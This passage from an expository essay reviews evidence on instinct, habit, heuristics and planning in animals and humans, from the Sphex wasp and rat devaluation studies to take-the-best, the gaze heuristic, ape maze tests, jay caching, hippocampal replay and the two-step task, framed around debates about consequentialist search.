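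A more famous example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow, and then comes out to drag the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version well known in cognitive science, this can repeat indefinitely, and one wasp did it forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

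Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its origin and found that the observations never supported such a rigid picture. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also described a colony of the same species in which the wasps learned, some sooner than others, to drag the cricket straight in, but he treated them as an exceptional minority. Keijzer reports the following results from researchers who later moved the prey of digger wasps.

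| Researcher | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | One wasp, tested on three days, dragged the prey in after about four, four and seven repeats |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then the wasp dragged the prey in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repeats |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke out of the loop, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

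The wasps also have reasons to repeat the visit. Teschner noticed that some of them turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skipped the visit would be facing the wrong way to pull. Brockmann thought the repeated visits help with prey that could get stuck in the entrance. The inspection serves a purpose in other species too. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial nest and showed that a wasp adjusts how much food she brings according to what she found on her last visit, even a day later, and she may be looking after several nests at once.

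The popular version goes back to a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. He probably took it from a popular biology book, which then describes the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph. Wooldridge left that wasp out, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated the story for thirty years. Müller, in *The Foundations of Cognition*, warns that people readily see human intentions in animals and even in thunderstorms. The wasp story shows that people can also make the opposite mistake.

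A wasp may break out of the loop without planning. The urge to inspect may weaken each time she acts on it, or another rule may take over, which is roughly how Baerends explained it. One of Teschner's wasps is harder to explain that way. She nested on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar was out of reach by the time she had turned round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. A single observation can't show whether she found this new solution by trial and error or by something closer to foresight.

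### Learning from reward

Learning from reward does within one lifetime what natural selection does over many. In the simplest model, an animal stores a value Q for each action. Whenever it takes the action and receives a reward r, it updates the value:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The part in brackets is the difference between the reward the animal got and the value it had stored. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves towards the new reward.

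At the planner's fork, a forager that learns this way eventually stores a value of about 8 for the left path, where it usually finds berries, and 6 for the right path, where it finds nuts. So it goes left, as the planner did.

Now it falls ill from berries eaten elsewhere, as the planner did, and berries become worthless to it. The stored value of left is still 8, because nothing has happened at the fork to change it. It goes left again and gets a reward of 0. With α = 0.1, the value becomes 8 + 0.1 × (0 − 8) = 7.2. That is still more than 6, so it goes left again, and the value falls to 6.48. After a third visit it is 5.83, and the forager switches to nuts. The planner switched without making any wasted trips.

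A higher learning rate would have helped after the illness, but slow learning is useful when rewards vary by chance. With α = 0.5, a single bad visit takes the value from 8 to 4. A healthy forager with that learning rate would abandon the better path the first time it found the bushes bare, which happens one day in five. Unless it sometimes tried the path that seemed worse, it would never discover its mistake. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 8, it takes three bare days in a row to drive the forager away, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

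Stored values have a more basic limit that tuning the learning rate can't fix. The stored 8 combines how likely the forager is to find berries with how much it wants them, and the forager cannot separate the two. It has stored how well going left has turned out but not what is at the end of the path, so if it stops wanting berries, it cannot work out that the value of going left should change.

### Outcome devaluation in rats

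Psychologists used this limit to tell habits from goal-directed actions. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, while the lever was unavailable, the researchers made some rats ill after they ate the first kind and others ill after they ate the second, so that each group learned to avoid the kind that had preceded its illness.

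When the rats got the lever back, those that had developed an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others. Both groups had been made ill, so a general reluctance to eat or move can't explain the difference. The rats must have stored which food the lever produced and combined that with how they now felt about the food. An animal that had stored only a value for pressing could not have done this.

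Pressing the lever produced no pellets during the test. If it had, a rat acting from habit would also have slowed down, because each press would have brought a pellet it disliked and lowered the stored value of pressing, as happened to the forager over three visits. Without pellets, pressing gradually declines in both groups, so any difference between them can come only from what the rats had learned before the test.

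Adams (1982) found that the result depends on how much training the rats had. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he devalued the food, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. This overtraining effect fits the everyday idea that an action starts out deliberate and becomes automatic with practice.

The way rewards are scheduled matters as well as the amount of practice. In 1983, Dickinson, Adams and David Nicholas compared two groups of rats that pressed a lever for food. One group earned food in proportion to how often they pressed, while the other could earn it only after a certain time had passed. Devaluation had less effect on the rats that had to wait. Pressing faster brought them hardly any more food, so they had less opportunity to learn that the food depended on what they did.

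The evidence for habit in these experiments is that a rat does not stop pressing the lever after the pellets have made it ill. A stored value may be driving the pressing, but the rat may also not have connected those pellets with the ones the lever used to deliver. Experimenters therefore also check that the rats still reject the food when they get it again.

### Attempts to produce habits in people

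Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported in 2009 that they had produced the overtraining effect in people. Volunteers pressed buttons to win two snacks, ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it, and then pressed the buttons again with no snacks to win. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. Brain scans showed that activity in part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, increased with training. Rats need the corresponding region to form habits.

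For years this was the only published demonstration of its kind in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people more habitual by training them for longer. Two directly repeated the snack experiment, and two used tasks in which people had to avoid something unpleasant. In the fifth, people learned which responses earned which rewards and then had to hold back when a reward lost its value. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change in value in any of the five experiments.

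These failures don't show that people have no habits. Laboratory participants know they are being watched, and they may think about each press in a way they wouldn't at home. The tests may also measure how well people use their knowledge of outcomes rather than how strong their habits are. De Wit and her colleagues raised this possibility about patients with compulsive disorders, who often do badly on such tests. These patients may have weakened goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

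Later studies have not fully settled the question. In a 2022 study by Eva Pool and colleagues, four laboratories followed a preregistered plan and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed people were, but that needs a separate test. In 2023, Rani Gera and colleagues ran the experiment outside the laboratory, using a phone app that people could open at any time of day to win rewards. In that setting, longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation.

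Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) revealed habits by limiting the time people had to respond. Participants practised for four days which button to press for each symbol, before the researchers changed some of the pairings. They learned the new pairings easily and made few mistakes when they could take their time. When they had to respond within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old button. They still had the old response, but normally replaced it before acting.

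Repetition alone doesn't show that someone is acting from habit in the strict sense. A commuter may take the same bridge every morning for ten years and still choose another route as soon as they hear that it has closed, whereas someone acting purely from habit would drive to the bridge anyway.

### Where the search is in a cat

In a discussion with Ngo about how a cat catches a mouse, Yudkowsky said that cats, as far as he knew, don't imagine outcomes and plan across many subjects as people do. On his account, when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small parts of its brain may change, and the next time a mouse appears, those parts just look up a pattern. None of them needs to search for anything, but the patterns all point towards catching the mouse because past failures and successes adjusted those parts in that direction.

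On this account, much of the search happened in the past. Yudkowsky admitted that this makes it harder to find the consequentialist parts of a cat by looking for brain regions that are searching now. He suggested identifying them by whether they change when the cat fails. If the visual cortex doesn't change after the cat misses a mouse, it isn't one of the consequentialist parts, even if the cat relies on it to see the mouse.

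But stored results of past outcomes may not explain all of a successful hunt. When the mouse dodges, the cat turns according to where the mouse is now. This is control, which can work without comparing options. Earlier in the same exchange, Yudkowsky also said that the cerebellum and motor cortex "have to find motor plans" that end with the cat catching the mouse, which sounds more like a search at the time of acting. An onlooker who sees only successful hunts can't tell how much stored results, control and search each contribute. A devaluation test could help. If mouse meat had made a cat ill away from the hunt, the experimenter could see whether it still stalked the next mouse in the same way, although a cat may also hunt for reasons unrelated to eating.

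Yudkowsky counted the results of past searches as part of an animal's consequentialism. He said that the same applies to people, except that people also do "more explicitly searchy things", and that this is part of why humans have spaceships and cats don't. So he did not claim that all human competence comes from planning.

### Whether stored rules are goal-directed

The case for calling instincts and habits goal-directed is that their goals explain their form. A complete description of a wasp's nerves would explain how she inspects her burrow, but not why wasps have nerves that make them do it. To explain that, we have to mention what inspecting achieved for earlier wasps. Arbital attributes most of the complex order on Earth to plans, designs, reinforced behaviour and selected genes, all of which were shaped by results that somebody predicted or that actually happened.

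One could also object that the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness confuses two kinds of explanation. A chess program looks for winning moves by executing instructions, and an organism could likewise pursue fitness by executing adaptations.

The argument against this is that a thing can serve a purpose that isn't represented anywhere inside it. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of a toaster, which won't redesign itself if you try to force a whole loaf into it. Its designer wanted toast and could have solved that problem, but the designer's intelligence is not in the toaster. The chess program differs from the toaster because its instructions include a way of scoring positions. If a programmer changes the scoring so that losing counts as winning, the program will start choosing moves that lead toward a loss on its next turn.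 The habitual forager has no comparable way of scoring outcomes, so its stored value for the left path stayed at 8 when berries became worthless.

How long a rule keeps failing after a change depends on how its results get stored. The forager needed three bad visits, and the freezing animals needed ten generations just for the useless rule to fall to half the population. While conditions stay the same, these rules can work as well as planning and take far less effort. Yudkowsky's claim that people succeed only insofar as they "shadow" consequentialism can therefore be true of instincts and habits if past search counts, but it is false of them if he meant search at decision time. The difference between past search and search at decision time matters most when information arrives before any reward does. A planner told that the berries are rotten can skip the trip, but a forager that learns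 only from reward has to make the trip to find out.

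## Simple decision rules in human judgement

A traveller choosing between two hotels they have never visited might book the one whose name they recognise. Psychologists call a simple rule like this a heuristic. It ignores some of the available information. Unlike a habit, which depends on past reward, it can apply to options the person has never tried.

### Two meanings of "heuristic"

The word "heuristic" comes from the Greek for finding out. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) note in *Homo Heuristicus* that the mathematician George Pólya used it for methods that help people find a proof, as opposed to the analysis that checks one. Chow (2011) compared how philosophers and psychologists have used the word since in *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture* and found no agreement. Some use it for a rule that guides a search and others for a rule that replaces one, so what they mean by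 saying that people think in heuristics depends on which sense they use.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon saw heuristics as ways to guide a search. In the late 1950s they built the General Problem Solver, a program they also meant as a theory of how people think. The program compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference.

Geffner, in *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions*, shows what such guidance saves with the example of finding the shortest route from Los Angeles to New York. A program that works outwards from Los Angeles, always moving on to the nearest city it hasn't yet dealt with, will find the best route to Mexico City before it gets to New York. People don't read maps like that. A heuristic search gives each city a score:

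score = distance travelled so far + estimated distance still to go

The program can estimate the remaining distance as the straight-line distance to New York. Mexico City is about 2,500 km from Los Angeles and 3,400 km from New York in a straight line, so any route through it is at least 5,900 km. The direct drive from Los Angeles to New York is about 4,500 km, so the program doesn't need to explore routes through Mexico City. No road is shorter than a straight line, so the estimate is never too high and the program will still find the shortest route.

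Someone who uses a heuristic in this way is searching at decision time, and how much they have to search depends on how good the estimate is. If the estimate is always zero, the program goes back to searching outwards in all directions. With a perfect estimate, it only has to look one step ahead and compare the next cities along the road.

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues mostly use "heuristic" for a rule that replaces search. Geffner similarly distinguishes finding a solution from executing one that already exists. He suggests that evolution has stored many solutions in animal brains, and that coming up with new ones seems distinctive of human intelligence.

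### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule called take-the-best as a model of how people make guesses from memory. One of their sample questions was whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know may still know other facts, or cues, that tend to go with size. Suppose they think the most reliable cue is being the national capital, then having a football club in the top division, then being the capital of a German state. They would proceed like this:

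1. Check whether they have heard of both cities. If they had heard of only one, they would choose it. They have heard of both, so they go on.
2. Try the most reliable cue. Neither city is the national capital, so this cue doesn't separate them.
3. Try the next cue. Both cities had top-division clubs when the paper came out, so this doesn't separate them either.
4. Try the next. Hamburg is a state of its own, while Cologne isn't the capital of its state. They stop here and choose Hamburg.

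Hamburg is indeed larger. The person ignores whatever else they know about the two cities, so they would still choose Hamburg even if the next five cues favoured Cologne.

Take-the-best searches memory for facts rather than comparing the outcomes of different actions. Its answer can still become part of a plan. A sales manager who uses it to guess that Hamburg is the larger of two cities may open an office there, in which case take-the-best has supplied part of the manager's world model.

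Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best by computer simulation, using German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and simulated people with varying knowledge of them. They compared it mainly with multiple regression, a statistical method that weights each cue and adds up the results. Both methods picked the larger city in about 66% of pairs, averaged over the levels of knowledge, but take-the-best used less information.

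In 1999, Jean Czerlinski and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 real-world data sets, fitting both methods to one half of each set and testing them on the other half.

| | Take-the-best | Multiple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the half used for fitting | 75% | 77% |
| Correct on the other half | 71% | 68% |
| Average number of cues used | 2.4 | 7.7 |

Regression did better on the cases it had been fitted to but worse on new ones. When it has to estimate many weights from few cases, it fits chance patterns in those cases along with the real one. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that when the sample of cities is small, take-the-best nearly always beats more sophisticated methods at comparing the remaining cities.

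Ignoring the later cues also loses no accuracy if each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Suppose three cues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1. A city that is ahead on the first cue should win even if it is behind on the other two, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. Take-the-best then always agrees with the weighted sum. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, a city that is ahead on the first cue but behind on the other two should lose by 4 to 5, but take-the-best still chooses it.

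Gigerenzer and Goldstein called their result an existence proof that a mechanism can do well in the real world without following the classical rules of rational inference. The simulations don't show that people use take-the-best. They also don't show that simple rules beat planning, because multiple regression doesn't plan either. The simulations used both methods only to judge facts, not to decide what to do about them.

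### Catching a ball

To predict where a high ball will land, a fielder would need to know its speed, direction and spin, as well as the wind. Collins's *The power of heuristics* describes an alternative that Gigerenzer made famous, the gaze heuristic. Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder looks at it, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant.

A little trigonometry explains why this works. If the ball is at height y above the fielder's eyes and the line of sight makes an angle θ with the ground, the horizontal distance to the ball is

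d = y / tan θ

When the fielder looks up at the ball at 45 degrees, tan θ is 1, so the ball's horizontal distance from the fielder equals its height. When the ball is 20 metres up, it is 20 metres away horizontally, and when it has dropped to 5 metres, it is 5 metres away. As long as the angle stays the same, the distance shrinks to zero as the height does, so the fielder reaches the ball without calculating where it will land.

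The gaze heuristic closely fits the as-if sense of goal-directed search. Fielders who start from different places all end up at the ball, and if a gust of wind holds the ball back, the angle changes and they adjust. But they don't search at decision time, because they don't compare places to run to. This is control, as in the guided missile that steers by formula. Whether there was a search in the past depends on how the fielder acquired the rule. Rules like this may explain some of the success of Ngo's footballer as he dribbles down the field.

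Holding the angle to the ball steady works only in some situations. If the ball is heading over a fence, an agent that only followed this rule would run into the fence. A human fielder notices the fence and gives up. Fielders also let the ball go if the referee has already stopped play, because catching it is no longer worth anything. So deciding whether to chase the ball may require a forecast, even though running to it does not.

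### The best rule for a limited mind

That a rule works well doesn't explain why people use it instead of some other rule. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to derive people's heuristics from the problem they face and the limits on their thinking. They define the best heuristic h* as

h* = argmax over h of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] )

Here u(result) is the utility of the decision heuristic h leads to, and the cost is the time and mental effort the person could have spent on something else. E stands for expected value, and "argmax" for the heuristic that makes the difference largest. Only heuristics a human brain could carry out are candidates.

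Suppose comparing two phone contracts line by line saves $10 on average and takes $3 worth of effort, while a quick look at the monthly price saves $9 and takes $1 worth. The quick look is better, with a net gain of $8 rather than $7. If the contract were ten times as large but took no more effort to read, the careful comparison would be better, with a net gain of $97 rather than $89. A simple rule is therefore best only when the stakes are low enough or thinking takes enough effort.

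Solving this equation resembles the calculation of a purely goal-directed agent, except that it ranks ways of deciding instead of actions. A person who had to do it before every decision would be worse off, since finding the best way to decide is even harder than finding the best action. Lieder and Griffiths therefore hold that people never solve the equation themselves. Evolution, childhood development and lifelong learning have already mostly solved it, and people only have to apply the result.

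In 2017, Lieder and colleagues derived a strategy from these principles before testing it on people. They studied a task in which people choose between several bets, each of which pays a different amount depending on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The players know how likely each colour is, but have to click to see what a bet would pay. The researchers used an automatic method to find the strategy that best balanced winnings against effort.

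When the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the others, this method produced a rule that nobody had described before. The player looks only at what the bets pay for the most likely colour and takes the first bet that pays enough. If that colour is brown and the player is content with 22 cents, they stop clicking as soon as they find a bet that pays 22 cents for brown. In a follow-up experiment, people used this rule for the kind of problem in which it is the best strategy.

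The new rule combines take-the-best, which uses only the most important piece of information, with satisficing, Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. Unlike the fielder, the player searches at decision time, considering one bet after another and checking what each could lead to. But they check only one possible outcome for each bet, and they stop long before they have compared all the bets. If Yudkowsky's fragments of consequentialism exist, this may be a laboratory example of one.

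*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, by Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, later made the same kind of comparison across many such tasks, with an experiment about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. People adapted their strategies to the task and generally made good use of their effort, but they gathered somewhat too little information. Earlier researchers had found that people gather too much when judging whether more dots are moving left or right. Lieder and Griffiths also report that when people had to plan, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, although they followed the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

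Even apparent mistakes can be sensible under this approach. If exactly one of two levers pays out on each turn, and it's the left one 70% of the time, someone who always pulls the left lever wins 70% of the time. People tend instead to pull it on about 70% of turns, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In 2014, Edward Vul and colleagues showed that a person would behave like this if they imagined a single outcome before each choice and acted on it. They calculated that imagining one outcome is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. When more money is at stake, imagining more outcomes is worthwhile, and people do shift towards always choosing the better option.

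### Optimal for some cost

A decision rule can be the best one under some assumption about how much effort deciding takes, even if no process picked it for that reason. For example, someone who chooses a phone contract by price alone is being careless if the other terms are easy for them to read, but is making the best use of their time if reading them is hard enough. A researcher who sees only the choice can assume whatever level of difficulty makes it look optimal. Shah raised the same problem about utility functions.

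Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article raise versions of this objection. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev points out that their method lets researchers keep revising their assumptions about people's limits until the model fits. In most experiments, he says, it isn't hard to find assumptions that make people look close to rational. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that the limited resource is time in studies of decisions but storage space in studies of memory, and that changing it with the subject invites just-so stories. They would rather use one limit throughout, the amount of information a system can carry.

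Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus doubt that any reasonable estimate of the mental effort saved could justify some of the mistakes people make. For example, parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords, and hundreds of people have died taking selfies.

Lieder and Griffiths replied that they assume optimality to generate hypotheses, and that even a long run of successes would not prove people to be optimal. They also said a rule has to be judged by its average performance across all the situations a person might meet, so a few disasters don't refute it. They added that a person only has to carry out a simple heuristic, which evolution may have discovered or the person may have learned from experience or copied from somebody else.

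The point about averages is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, especially since Lieder and Griffiths add that human memory may be optimal for our ancestors' environment and not for ours. Nobody can now measure how often our ancestors needed to remember particular things. This objection applies much less to the study of bets, because the researchers derived the strategy first and then looked for it in people. The study is good evidence that people's strategies fit the demands of the task, but it doesn't show how the players came to use them. They might have thought of the rule during the first few rounds, learned it by trial and error, or already learned it while shopping. Lieder and Griffiths name three possible searches but don't show which one took place.

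Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, argue that researchers should judge a way of reasoning by how well it works where it applies and by how widely it applies. The gaze heuristic would score high on the first measure and low on the second. They call their account "consequentialist", but the researcher is the one who looks at the consequences, and a rule someone found by luck could score as well as one that took a million years to evolve.

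### Evolved, learned and taught rules

The strongest case for an evolved rule is the gaze heuristic. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, bats, birds and dragonflies keep their prey at a constant visual angle as they chase it, and dogs do the same with a Frisbee. Since nobody teaches dragonflies to hunt, this is evidence that the rule evolved in them, but it is weaker evidence that it evolved in people. Such distantly related species may have arrived at the rule separately, and a dog or a child could learn it by practice, since children take years to become good at catching. Studies of young animals that have never chased anything would be needed to tell whether the rule is evolved or learned.

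People also teach a version of the same rule, so we can't tell from a rule's form where it came from. Sailors learn that if another ship is getting closer and its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide.

People must learn the order of the cues in take-the-best, because beliefs about things like German football clubs are not inherited. The tendency to stop at the first good reason could be much older. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention that male toads decide whether to fight a rival using one cue, the pitch of its croak, which they use to judge its size. However, they claim only that mechanisms like theirs could have arisen through evolution.

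Studies of children ought to help, and two of the commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths discuss them. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin found that six- and seven-year-olds combine what they see with what they have learned as well as adults do if the task is simple enough. Children's poor results on harder tasks may therefore come from limited memory and attention rather than a missing ability. But Bejjanki and Aslin objected that Lieder and Griffiths had not addressed how people come to use such abilities. The other commentary discusses what happens when a child settles on a rule because their memory is small and then keeps it after their memory has grown. The adult's rule would fit a limit that no longer exists, much as the freezing animals kept responding to hawks that had died out.

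*Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, makes the broader claim that evolution found our biases by a directed search, because each exploits some regularity in the world, and that culture then continued the search. This is a reasonable guess about the order of events, but the essay cites no evidence for it.

Taught rules have the best-documented origins, since teachers and manuals leave records. Pilots follow checklists that other people wrote because relying on memory had failed too often. Other people had already searched for a good rule, either by thinking it through or in response to an accident. Chess teachers tell pupils to control the centre. A beginner can follow this advice instead of calculating, and a stronger player can use it to decide which moves to calculate first.

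## Planning by imagining outcomes

Planning means using a world model to search at decision time, as a strong chess player does when working out a line of moves before touching a piece. It is the part of human decision-making that most clearly fits the word "consequentialist". Experimenters can't directly observe an animal or a person imagining an outcome, so they have to find choices that a subject could get right by looking ahead but not by repeating previously rewarded actions.

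### Keys in nested boxes

Around 1970, the zoologist Jürgen Döhl had a chimpanzee choose between two keys. One opened the first of five locked transparent boxes. Each box held the only key to the next, and the last held food. The other key opened the first of another five boxes, mixed in with these, that led to nothing. The chimpanzee learned to take the key that led to food. In *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007), Yudkowsky cited the experiment as evidence that backward chaining from a goal to an action is not strictly limited to humans, though he knew of no animal outside the primates that could do it.

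A chimpanzee can solve the problem by working backward from the food. She looks for the key that fits the box containing the food, sees which box holds that key, and continues until she reaches one of the two keys she can choose. She has only two options, but she has to follow a chain of five boxes without touching any of them.

If the same keys always lay in the same boxes, she wouldn't need to look ahead. Each key would gradually acquire a stored value from what followed it, as the left path did for the forager. *Great apes can defer exchange* raises the same possibility about apes that chose an object they could later swap for food, since trainers had rewarded them many times for handing it over. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* describes another simple explanation, chaining, in which an animal strings together steps it learned separately.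 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box and, in separate sessions, to climb on a fixed box and peck at a toy banana. When they later put the banana out of reach, some birds pushed the box under it and climbed up.

If an experimenter moves the keys to different boxes between trials, stored values become useless. An animal that traces the new arrangement correctly has worked out where an action leads before taking it. Critics can object that a chimpanzee trained with one box, then two, then three has only learned a routine for tracing chains. But it still has to apply that routine to each new arrangement, as a child who has drilled long division still has to work out each new problem.

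Völter and Call (2014), in *Younger apes and human children plan their moves in a maze task*, describe related work by Döhl and Bernhard Rensch. A young chimpanzee, Julia, used a magnet to drag a metal ring through a maze under a transparent panel. Her first move committed her to one of two arms, and she learned to follow the paths with her eyes before moving, waiting for up to 75 seconds. After 2,215 trials she did about as well as biology students who were new to the mazes. The waiting is good evidence of search at decision time, because an animal running a stored response would gain nothing by waiting.

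Völter and Call nevertheless thought that most earlier results with apes required looking only one step ahead. Their own experiment did not include the long training. Twelve great apes and 24 children had to move a reward down through gaps in a vertical maze while avoiding traps. The researchers arranged the traps differently in each of 24 trials. Younger apes and five-year-olds planned up to two steps beyond the current one, and four-year-olds planned one.

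Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013), in *A novel test of planning ability*, gave orangutans and bonobos a box of rotating paddles, with food on one of them. The apes did poorly when they had to turn other paddles first, perhaps because they found it hard to resist acting on the food straight away. When they could start with the paddle that held the food, most of them managed sequences of up to three turns. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, found that children and adults also struggled when they had to choose both tools for a task before using either, although the adults did solve the task. Much planning seems to take place between actions, so an animal that fails to plan everything in advance may still be able to plan.

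Fragaszy et al. (2003) looked for signs of whether animals plan forwards from the start or backwards from the goal. Four chimpanzees and three capuchin monkeys steered a cursor through computer mazes. The chimpanzees and one capuchin made more mistakes at the choices furthest from the goal. One would expect this if they traced the route backwards and lost track of it on the way, but also if a short stretch of maze is easier to work out than a long one.

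### Scrub-jays and the next morning

Western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) used this to test whether the birds provide for a need they don't have yet. On each of six successive mornings, they put each jay in one of two compartments, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. On the sixth evening the jays could hide food in both compartments for the first time, and they hid more in the one where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment the two compartments had different kinds of breakfast, and the jays tended to hide in each compartment the kind it lacked.

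In other experiments, jays had hidden food several times and learned which hiding places brought rewards, so learning from reward could explain where they hid it. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* that such learning can't explain Raby's results, because her birds had only one chance to hide food and had never collected any from those compartments. But the psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another simple explanation, which is that jays may tend to put each kind of food where they have not encountered it before. That would spread their stores more evenly and protect the food from thieves, and a bird could do it without thinking about tomorrow.

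Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which the two explanations predict opposite behaviour. Over nine days, nine Eurasian jays rotated through three compartments, A, B and C, one per day, while the food alternated daily between two kinds, such as peanuts and macadamias. A bird that got peanuts in A on day 1 would get macadamias there on day 4, peanuts on day 7 and, if the pattern continued, macadamias on day 10. A jay that plans should therefore hide peanuts in A, so that it has both foods on day 10. A jay that follows the spreading rule should hide macadamias there, because it has had them in A only once and peanuts twice.

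The birds did neither, and instead spread their stores evenly over the three compartments. They did the same in a second experiment that compared food with no food instead of two different foods. This is weak evidence against planning, since a bird that can plan may still fail to notice two overlapping cycles, and the species was different from Raby's. But it makes the case for planning in jays much less secure than people often assume. According to *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, scrub-jays will also go on hiding food when they get no reward from recovering it. So the urge to hide food looks like an instinct, and any planning they do concerns where to put it.

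The best-known critics of such evidence were the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis. In *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (1997), they argued that the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones sets humans apart from other animals. They said this ability includes imagining a state of mind different from one's present one, as someone does when shopping for breakfast after a large dinner. Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* reports that Corballis later changed his mind. In a 2013 article, he cited the activity of nerve cells in rats as his reason.

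### Place cells that trace a path

Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers who know each cell's place can work out from the firing where the rat is. Sometimes, when the rat is standing still, the cells for a series of places fire in order within about a tenth of a second, as though the rat were running along a path.

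Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) recorded these sequences in an open arena two metres square with 36 small wells. One well, the "home" well, reliably held a reward, and the researchers changed its location every day. The rats alternated between fetching that reward and searching for another, which could be in any of the remaining wells. They therefore had to reach home from many starting points, often by a new route. *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, a review, reports that when a rat was away from the home well, the sequences tended strongly to start where the rat was and end at the goal.

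The sequences need not determine which path the rat chooses, even though they look like imagined journeys. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* shows with a computer model that a network of place cells could produce them without comparing routes. In the model, a memory of the goal biases the connections between cells, and a burst of activity then travels towards the goal. The paper also notes that real rats usually show several sequences heading in different directions before they set off, which makes it less likely that one sequence dictates the route. This pattern would fit a rat that considers several routes, but only if something in its brain then scores them.

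Other findings also suggest a weaker link between these sequences and the rats' choices. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, the paths that the cells traced ahead of the rats grew longer as the rats learned where the reward was, by about as much on error trials as on correct ones. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that rats can take a new route to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus, and therefore without these sequences. The goal in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment moved daily, so their rats may have depended more on the hippocampus.

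*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026) recorded neural activity in animals during the three seconds before they left a starting point. The sequences of activity already differed according to where the animal was about to go, which ties them to a coming choice more closely than the earlier work did. To show that rats use these sequences to plan, an experimenter would have to change a sequence and see the rat change its route.

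### The two-step task

Human planning is easier to study because people can play games with rules that an experimenter controls. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the game that is now standard. Players first choose between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time (a common transition) and to a blue screen 30% of the time (a rare one). Right does the reverse. On the screen they reach, players choose between two more symbols, each with its own probability of paying out. These probabilities drift slowly, so players have to keep learning.

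Suppose you choose left, land on the blue screen by the rare route, and win. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because choosing left led to a win. A planner becomes more likely to choose right, because it knows that the win came from something on the blue screen and that right usually leads there.

| Result of choosing left | Habit learner leans towards | Planner leans towards |
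|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Left | Left |
| Rare transition, win | Left | Right |
| Common transition, no win | Right | Right |
| Rare transition, no win | Right | Left |

To put numbers on the second row, let every value start at 0.5 and the learning rate be 0.1. The habit learner raises the value of left to 0.55 and leaves right at 0.5. The planner raises the value of the blue screen to 0.55 instead, and then calculates:

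right = 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.535

left = 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.515

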